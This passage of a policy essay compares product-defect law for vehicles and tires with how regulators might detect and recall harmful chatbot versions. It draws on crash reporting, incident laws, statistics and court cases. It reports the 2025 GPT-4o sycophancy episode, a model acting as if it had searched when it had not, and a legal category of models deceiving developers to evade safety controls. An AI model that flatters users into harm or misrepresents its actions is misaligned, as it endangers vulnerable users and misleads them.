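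In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by auto insurers, published an independent check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Waymo's overall rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven least.

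These results are good for Waymo, but insurers want more data before they change their prices. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, says its members still need credible data on how often claims occur, how much they cost and what caused them (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

The method works for Waymo because collisions are easy to recognize, the cars log their miles, and human drivers provide a natural comparison. IIHS could not repeat it for any other robotaxi company. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but neither company had published its driverless mileage, so there was no way to tell whether those counts were high or low.

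### Crash reports for automated driving

IIHS used crash reports collected under an NHTSA order, the closest thing to early warning reporting for AI. Since 2021 the order has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving, or helping to drive, within 30 seconds of the impact. It applies to fully automated systems such as Waymo's and to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

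For either kind, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to a hospital, sets off an air bag, or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It also has five days to report a crash in which a fully automated vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report certain less serious crashes involving fully automated vehicles monthly, including those with more than $1,000 in expected property damage.

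According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has "notice" of a crash under the order once it receives information about it from any source, including a news story, an insurance claim or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts. A rule like this would have required Firestone to report each of its injury claims, which the company said it had not analyzed for trends until 2000.

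But the crash counts are hard to compare. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on owners to call, so the better-equipped company can look more dangerous. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and crash description out of the public files.

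Before it could use the reports, IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicates and then about a quarter of the remaining incidents, including some that had happened off public roads or were not really crashes. It judged only 22 percent of the 736 left serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police. In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked the agency to require monthly mileage by location and to stop companies from blacking out whole crash descriptions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, also told NHTSA that the data were of limited use for analysis because nobody had adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles.

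In May NHTSA left the order unchanged. It said the order was an early-warning tool for finding individual crashes worth investigating and was not designed to produce adjusted rates. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give IIHS another chance to ask for mileage. NHTSA's position is defensible for a defects office, since a single report can justify an investigation. But if an agency collects crash reports without mileage, it will have difficulty telling whether crashes are increasing because a fleet is becoming less safe or only because it is growing.

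### Reporting laws for general-purpose models

Chatbots fall outside NHTSA's order. Several newer laws require AI companies to report incidents, but most of them are aimed at disasters.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
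| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the widest disruptions | Postponed, to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

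The EU has the widest definition of a serious incident. It covers any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because they usually cause harm through something a person decides to do. Providers of general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office only if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

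The EU's high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Reporting for these systems was due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to delay the rules it depends on. A hospital's diagnostic software can still fall under the older reporting rules for medical devices.

California's law sets a much higher bar. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

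1. someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and a person is killed or hurt as a result
2. a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning roughly that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage
3. developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

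One teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot would not ordinarily meet any of these conditions. The companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the reports confidential and will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so it will probably miss the same cases. It does give companies less time to report.

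This focus is reasonable for laws meant to prevent catastrophes, because a regulator looking for reports of a stolen model should not have to search through thousands of complaints about bad advice. But the Firestone 500 caused many separate accidents, each killing or injuring a few people at most. A chatbot with a comparable defect could hurt people for years without triggering a report in California.

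### Collections built from news

Two collections, both open to the public, try to cover everything else. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, holds well over 1,000 incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors group news stories and other reports about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the world's news and sort them by type.

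Both collections depend on journalists, so they record the harms that make good stories. The federal crash reports give a rough idea of how much the collections miss. Nearly four in five of the 736 crashes that IIHS examined were too minor for most drivers to report to the police, and few of those can have made the news. Reporters also follow robotaxis unusually closely, so the collections probably miss even more of the less newsworthy harms, such as a wrong answer about a tax form.

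The collections are still useful for finding kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. They are a poor measure of whether a harm is becoming more common, because the number of entries rises with press interest as well as the number of incidents, much as complaints about the 500 did in 1978.

### The missing usage figures

No public body yet routinely receives both counts of harm from general-purpose models and figures for how much people use them. The laws and lawsuits of 2026 have not changed this, though some of the data now exists separately.

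The European Union comes closest to having the data to calculate an incident rate. Since 2023 its Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI was giving such figures for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. Providers of the most powerful models also report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission could in principle divide incidents by users, but the result would be crude. Monthly users are a poor measure of exposure because someone who asks for a recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day. The incident reports also cover only cases in which the provider has learned of a harm and accepted that its model may have contributed.

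Starting in July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress, the chatbot got better at detecting distress, or more people used it. The law does not require operators to report usage figures, which would help distinguish these explanations.

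AI providers already have much of the data a regulator would need. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. The figure does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been suicidal anyway and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But OpenAI could calculate the same rate for each model it releases. The company chose what to measure and when to publish it, and no regulator receives the same figure from its competitors.

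## How to tell whether one model version is causing the harm

Even if every provider published a rate of harm, a regulator deciding what to recall would need to know which model version produced each harmful reply. NHTSA could usually identify the type of tire that had failed by reading a number on its sidewall. Chatbot app users seldom have a comparable identifier, and several other parts of the product could have caused the same harm.

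### From sidewall number to version number

NHTSA has required an identification number on nearly every new tire since January 1971. According to NHTSA's *Tire Identification and Recordkeeping* (2014), the number begins with a code for the plant, followed by codes for the tire's size and other features, and ends with the week and year of manufacture. The owner of a Montgomery Ward Grappler tire could therefore use the number to find out that Firestone had made it. The rules also provide for registering buyers so that the maker can write to them about a recall.

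Investigators could use the number to find a bad group of tires before anyone understood the fault. Krueger and Mas calculated that by 2000, owners had returned one in every 400 tires made at Decatur in 1995 because of tread separation. Yet Firestone and Ford's laboratory tests had not found any single defect that explained the failures.

A provider could make its models equally traceable by keeping three records:

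1. a version identifier, stored with every reply, that stands for the exact weights, instructions, filters and settings in use
2. logs of conversations, kept long enough to match a complaint that arrives months later
3. a dated history of changes, including which users received each one

A model's public name doesn't identify its version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under that name. Even researchers with full transcripts may not know which version wrote the replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers did not know which model had written 26 percent of the replies in the excerpts they selected.

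### Other possible causes

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
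| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Because each change reached different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The company found the third by removing lines from the instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Businesses that connected their own software directly to the same models through an API were unaffected, so a recall of "Opus 4.6" would have covered them unnecessarily.

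The hardware a model runs on can also affect the quality of its replies. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and in August and September 2025 three overlapping bugs degraded some replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one of them affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Two people could have sent the same question to the same model at the same moment and received replies of different quality.

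Deployers also make the cause harder to identify, since a model can behave differently in their products than in the provider's own app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using another AI model to play a user drawn to conspiracies or delusions. GPT-4o's harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

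Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August benchmark that used the same API name and opening prompts. In August, harmful behaviors outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviors outnumbered harmful ones. An investigator who tested "GPT-5" in October to check a complaint from August could have wrongly cleared the August version.

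A single conversation can also involve more than one model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI said it was beginning to send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models that reason before they reply. This may well protect users, but it distorts comparisons between models. The model that receives the most distressed people will probably have the worst outcomes even if it handles them best, just as intensive care has a higher death rate than other wards.

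Users' choices matter too, much as load and pressure do for a tire. People can choose a chatbot's personality, let it remember past chats, or talk to it for hours. When Moore and colleagues gave the same model version 350 more messages from a conversation's history, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent.

### Detecting a doubling of a rare harm

Suppose that a serious event follows one in a million conversations with the old version, and that a new version doubles the rate. A regulator wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the change and accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk of a false alarm. The formula given earlier, with 1.28 as the value of z₂ for 90 percent, yields:

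E = [(3.09 + 1.28) ÷ (2 × (√2 − 1))]² ≈ 28

The new version must therefore handle enough conversations to produce 28 events at the old rate, or 28 million if people report every case. The regulator would raise an alarm at 47 reports, and a doubled rate would produce 56 on average. If people report only 1 case in 100, the test needs 2.8 billion conversations. (A common shortcut gives 24 expected events, and so 24 million or 2.4 billion conversations, but the chance of detection is then only about 85 percent.)

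How long this takes depends on the size of the product. The table assumes that each user has five conversations a week.

| Share of cases reported | Conversations needed | Product with 100,000 weekly users | Product with 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 million | 56 weeks | 70 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 280 million | 11 years | 12 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 2.8 billion | 108 years | 5 days |

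A product as large as ChatGPT gets plenty of use, so the delay comes from waiting for the harm to occur and for someone to report it. For a small companion app, counting rare injuries will almost never reveal that their rate has doubled, so a regulator would have to rely on individual cases or on tests of the model.

The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the old rate precisely, tests only once, and can match every event to a version. It also assumes that events are independent, and that the same kinds of people use both versions and report harm equally often. These assumptions make the estimate optimistic. If the regulator has to measure the old rate at the same time, in a comparison group of equal size, each group needs about 56 million conversations instead of 28 million. If a quarter of the reports don't identify the version, the regulator needs a third more conversations.

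Changes in reporting are more serious, because extra data will not fix them. If news coverage raises the reporting rate from 1 case in 100 to 2 in 100, an unchanged model will appear to cause twice as much harm. Consumer reports about the Firestone 500 rose twelvefold in five months of 1978, mostly because of publicity.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07 percent, or about 560,000 of 800 million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

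Many of these people would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, and there are enough of them to hide real harm. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million users die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, close to the world average. That would mean 80,000 deaths a year, or more than 1,500 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have talked to it shortly before they died. If it raised the rate by 1 percent, it would cause 800 more deaths a year, but nobody could see the increase in the total.

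The estimates also depend on an imperfect detector. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 1 message in 10,000. If a detector caught 90 percent of such messages and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, only about one flagged message in twelve would be genuine. A new version could raise the number of flags by changing how people phrase things, without making anyone ill. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

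Comparing versions helps account for some of the harm that would have happened anyway, because mostly the same people use the product before and after an update. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent relative to the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard cases found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. These results are reasonable evidence that the replies improved, but they do not measure what happened to the people who read them.

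### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one case, the problem was clearly tied to a particular version. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. The model praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The cause lay in training, where reward signals score a model's replies and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and people often reward agreement. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

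The ChatGPT version known internally as HH did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that people in such trials preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH felt off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

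Users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, while Firestone took six years from its first internal warnings to a recall.

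The speed was largely due to the kind of fault. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so users could notice it without being injured, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The behavior had also changed abruptly on a known date. A fault that appeared in one conversation in a million would have been harder to notice and to trace to a particular date.

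The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been at fault. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would therefore have shown that HH was worse, but understated how far it fell short of an acceptable model.

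### Harm that builds up over months

The more serious cases developed more slowly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. For some users, the effects lasted weeks or months. Adam Raine, whose parents later sued OpenAI, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April, so his conversations may have spanned more than one version of GPT-4o.

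When harm develops slowly, it can be blamed on the wrong version. Suppose a crisis typically follows eight weeks of heavy use, and the provider updates the model every four weeks. Most crises will then occur under a version the person has used only briefly, after longer use of earlier versions. Crises caused by an old version will at first be counted against a safer new one, while a dangerous new version will seem safe until the crises it causes begin to appear. NHTSA had a similar problem with Wilderness tires that were still fairly new, but each tire kept the same construction throughout its life.

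An analyst could reduce the error by adding up each person's hours on every version and allowing for a delay between use and harm. But heavy use is hard to interpret. When OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have talked to it more.

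### Staged releases with comparison groups

Assigning versions at random is the most direct way to separate these explanations. If a provider gives the new version to a random half of its users and keeps the rest on the old one, the two groups will be similar and see the same news. A lasting difference in harm must then come from the version or from chance. Companies already do this to compare products. In April 2026 Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

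The main weakness of a trial is that it can reveal only the effects that someone measures. In its trial of HH, OpenAI measured whether users liked the model, and they did. Smaller experiments can measure other effects. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared people who worked on problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and the less sycophantic one led them to correct more of their mistaken beliefs. Detecting rare injuries would require tens of millions of conversations per group. To detect slow harm, the provider would have to keep people on one version for months, and it could not decently continue once it suspected that the version was dangerous.

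When all users change version at once, researchers can compare trends before and after the change without the provider's help. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) did this with posts in an online community for people with AI partners, looking for a sudden jump or a change in trend after GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025. But anything else that happened that week, including press coverage of the release, could produce the same jump, and the posts recorded people's moods and interests rather than injuries.

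### Replaying conversations on other versions

A provider can also take a logged conversation, cut it off after a user's message and have another version write the next reply. The user's words stay the same, so any difference between the replies comes from the model, its settings or chance.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this with about 1.3 million conversations, after automatically removing identifying details. They predicted how often new models would misbehave in 20 ways. When the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations,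 but the real figure was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test setup and the live service.

Replay works best for common behaviors. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. Replay also can't show what a person would have done after reading a different reply.

Replaying old conversations through a newer model can exaggerate the difference between the two versions. Moore and colleagues replayed 589 excerpts from harmed users' conversations. In the originals, 86.2 percent of the replies showed delusion-related behavior, such as endorsing a user's false belief. When GPT-5.4 answered the same messages, the figure was 15.6 percent. But when the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure was only 50.3 percent, so much of the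 apparent improvement did not come from the newer model.

The researchers chose the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. The reruns may also have lacked the original instructions, the chatbot's memory of other conversations or the exact version of GPT-4o. It is fairer to compare the two reruns with each other, and that comparison, 50.3 percent against 15.6 percent, still favors GPT-5.4 by a wide margin.

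### Letting outsiders see the data

Providers hold most of the evidence, as Firestone did, so independent researchers have looked for other ways to get it. Williams and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. The test identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That accuracy could help an outsider choose what to investigate, but it would be weak support for a recall.

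Users can also share their own records. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that the assistant had begun doing less research before editing code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's later account, though the company did not confirm every claim. For psychological harm, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. GPT-4o wrote about nine in ten of the chatbot messages, but this is not evidence that it was worse than other models, because it was the default in ChatGPT for much of the period and the collection has no comparison group of people who were not harmed.

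Privacy limits all of this work. The 1.3 million conversations at OpenAI included none from temporary chats, business accounts or users who had not allowed the company to use their data for improving its models. According to a company statement quoted by Willison in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's privacy controls in 2025 limited its own engineers' access to faulty replies, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. A long conversation can identify someone through details of their work, family or illness, even after names are removed. Moore and colleagues had eight people check the short excerpts by hand, and withheld the longer histories because they could not reliably anonymize them. An outside investigator would most need those longer histories to study harm that builds up over months.

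## What the law requires to call a product, or a model's behavior, defective

Even if a harm is traced to one model version, that version may not be legally defective. US law has no settled test for defects in chatbots, but it has one for vehicles and tires, which judges developed largely in lawsuits between the government and General Motors. Two of the main rulings were recent when NHTSA pressed Firestone to recall the 500, so both had some idea of what NHTSA would have to prove in court.

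### Failures in normal operation

The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 defines a defect circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the word a usable meaning in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, 518 F.2d 420 (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*.

General Motors put a three-piece wheel on about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960–65 model years, and some of the wheels broke. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks, often with heavy campers. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures was a defect, whatever the cause. General Motors argued that a failure should count only if the truck was loaded within the weight limits in the owner's manual.

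The appeals court rejected both definitions. It held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse and neglect that the maker could reasonably foresee, but the court excluded failures from ordinary age and wear. A "significant" number need only be more than trivial, judged by the part's failure rate, its importance to safety and the failure rates of comparable parts. The court treated the 436 failures among some 810,000 wheels, about 1 in 1,900, as significant, though General Motors had never denied that many wheels had failed.

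The government can prove a defect from a part's performance record alone, without explaining why the part fails. Once it shows enough failures, the court presumes that they happened in normal use unless the maker proves gross, unforeseeable abuse. For parts that owners expect to replace, the government must first show that the failures came before the usual replacement age. That requirement would apply to tires, and it fits NHTSA's principle that a tire should wear out before it breaks.

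The government still didn't win outright, because some of its own witnesses had loaded their trucks far beyond the limits. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether General Motors could have foreseen this overloading. The company had weakened its defense by attaching a plate to each truck that listed a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, when the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds.

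### Unreasonable risk

NHTSA can require a recall only if a defect also creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerned a steering part that broke on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. General Motors accepted that the part was defective but said it broke mainly during parking and other slow turns. Its expert estimated a less than 1 percent chance of even one death among the roughly 40,000 cars still in use.

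The court found the risk unreasonable anyway. General Motors had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of neighboring model years. Some arms had broken while people were driving, and when an arm breaks, the driver loses control of the car. Judge Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part. He thought the company should have a chance to prove that the failures were harmless, but that it should have to gather the accident data to do so. He reasoned that a maker can ask its dealers and customers, so it should not rely on a lack of complaints.

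Later in 1977, the D.C. Circuit applied *Pitman Arms* to carburetors that caused engine fires. The court was willing to call even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable when the danger was so plain.

### The case NHTSA lost

NHTSA's case against the 1980 X-cars, a line of General Motors compacts, shows where this approach can fail. Drivers complained that the rear wheels locked too early under braking and made the car spin. By February 1985 the agency had more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable cases, and company documents in which test drivers reported the same problem before the cars went on sale.

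In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987), Judge Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for General Motors after 113 days of trial. A wheel that breaks has plainly failed, but any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road. Jackson described skidding as an interaction of driver, brakes and road surface that can happen even when every part works as designed. The government therefore had to prove that the skids were premature, which drivers could not reliably judge.

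In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld the trial judge's ruling for General Motors. The company and NHTSA had tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars, and the X-cars' brakes performed at least as well as the others'. No test reproduced the reported spins. The court did not require NHTSA to find an engineering cause, but it let the trial judge count the lack of one against the agency because the rest of the evidence was circumstantial.

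Publicity had also contaminated the complaints. In January 1983 NHTSA gave television networks film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. General Motors and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast, they had received only 124 complaints about the 611,651 X-cars still at issue, a rate similar to that of cars NHTSA had investigated and cleared.

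The D.C. Circuit also discussed an earlier dispute over Ford automatic transmissions that slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA had more than 23,000 reports, and Ford's failure rate was much higher than its competitors'. The agency still settled without a recall, partly because the driver's own actions seemed critical to the malfunction and a defect would have been hard to prove.

The Firestone 500 case was much closer to the wheels case than to the X-car case. A tire that has lost its tread is visibly broken, and customers had returned millions of 500s before the publicity of 1978. Many complaints about chatbots look more like the X-car skids, which did not by themselves show that anything had broken.

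### Applying the test to a chatbot

Under *Wheels*, a chatbot's normal operation would include much more than the uses its provider recommends. People ask chatbots about medicines, confide in them at night and lie about their age. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it could hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. Terms of use forbidding these conversations would help OpenAI little if it also advertised ChatGPT as safe for families, because the advertising would conflict with the terms, as General Motors' manual did with the plate on its trucks. An elaborate jailbreak might count as gross abuse, but it would become foreseeable once thousands of people were copying it.

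A warning about a product may not count as notice of a defect. In 1969 General Motors wrote to truck owners about the danger of overloading. The D.C. Circuit found the letters inadequate as defect notices because the company blamed certain uses and never admitted that the wheels had a problem. A disclaimer under the chat box that the model can make mistakes has the same weakness.

The court also recognized that a part could be defective in one kind of use but not another. Police cars, for example, are driven harder than family cars. Similarly, a model could be defective as a teenager's companion but acceptable as a programming assistant. Limiting the finding to the dangerous use would spare other users an unnecessary recall.

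A chatbot may answer a question safely 99 times and dangerously the next. One bad reply proves that the failure is possible, and it may remain possible even if the next reply is safe. Investigators would need to define the failure in advance, such as giving a suicide method to someone who has said they want to die, and then repeat the same conversation many times. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100, they would need 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

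A product can be defective even if its failures are random. Nobody could predict which truck wheel would break. In *Pitman Arms*, Leventhal distinguished the occasional lemon, which buyers have to accept, from a fault that runs through a whole class of cars. Faults limited to one copy of a model are rare, because everyone using the same version gets the same weights. Unless a server or chip is malfunctioning, a dangerous tendency is present throughout the version.

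Some failures are harder to define than others. A pharmacist can say whether a dose is wrong, but whether a reply is too flattering is a matter of degree, as is whether a skid is premature. Experts can at least read a saved conversation, whereas the X-car drivers could offer only their memory of a skid that lasted a few seconds.

A regulator could compare a chatbot's failure rate with those of other chatbots that have the same use and are given the same conversations. It could also compare the model with an earlier version, much as the court compared sales of Cadillac steering arms across model years. Neither comparison would reveal a fault that all chatbots share. To look for one, the regulator could examine other ways people get the same help, such as a search engine or a telephone helpline, but these attract different people with different needs. The *Wheels* test allows for this problem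 because the failure rates of comparable products are only one consideration.

**How many failures are more than trivial**

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users who each hold five conversations a week, and one conversation in a million goes dangerously wrong. That makes 260,000 failures a year, or about one for every 3,800 users, which is not far from the 1 wheel in 1,900 that broke over several years. If the rate were one in a billion, there would still be 260 failures a year, though only one for every 3.8 million users.

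At this scale, almost any fault produces a large number of failures, so the number alone is weak evidence of a defect and severity has to matter more. The carburetor ruling suggests that a small number of replies encouraging suicide could be enough to show a defect, while millions of wrong answers to quiz questions would not. But the comparison is imperfect, because an engine fire endangers whoever is in the car, whereas a person may ignore a terrible reply. A regulator would need evidence of how often such replies lead to injury.

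### How well the test fits

The vehicle test suits AI in one important way, because under *Wheels* a regulator could act on the record of what a model did without explaining why. Engineers often cannot explain from billions of weights why a model gave a particular answer, so a law that required an explanation would excuse the least understood systems. The presumption of normal use would also require the provider, which usually has the conversation logs, to prove unusual misuse.

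A provider would reply that people haven't agreed on what a general-purpose chatbot should do, whereas drivers know what to expect of a wheel. Some people want a chatbot to discuss suicide frankly, and others want it to stop and give a helpline number. Users also steer the output by supplying half the words in a conversation that can last for months, so the provider could describe a harmful exchange the way Jackson described a skid.

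It is harder to call a behavior defective when it also has benefits. The D.C. Circuit reports that Jackson's second reason for his decision was that a car that locks its rear wheels later will lock its front wheels sooner and take longer to stop. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses more medical questions will give dangerous advice less often, but it will also turn away people with no doctor to ask. General Motors showed that X-cars had fewer accidents overall than some rivals, and a chatbot's provider might argue that its users are better off on average. The government answered General Motors that an overall accident rate mostly reflects other causes and can hide a rare fault, and the same answer applies to the provider's argument.

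These objections narrow the test, but it would still work for failures that outsiders can define and reproduce, such as a wrong drug dose or sexual messages to an account registered to a child. A product's general benefits don't excuse a fault that the provider could remove without losing those benefits. For diffuse harms such as emotional dependence, a regulator would probably face the same difficulties NHTSA had with the X-cars, and it would need comparative tests as well as complaints.

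### Software as a product in the United States

Vehicle regulators have already extended the test to software. In a guidance bulletin on automated driving technology, NHTSA (2016) said it regards software and later updates as motor vehicle equipment. If the agency knows the cause of a software hazard, it considers the software defective even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. It may also find a defect if a maker neglects security updates, or if a driving system doesn't account for distracted drivers who have to take back control. The bulletin has no legal force, but it describes a second way to establish a defect, which would suit ordinary bugs in the software around a model because engineers can usually trace them.

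This law doesn't cover chatbots outside cars, so disputes about them have played out mainly in private lawsuits. Product liability law determines whether a maker owes compensation to an injured person. Under strict liability, the injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Strict liability generally applies to products, not services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically viewed software as a service.

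The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Character.AI's developer argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the main claims to proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), the decision treats the app as a product if the alleged defect lies in its design.

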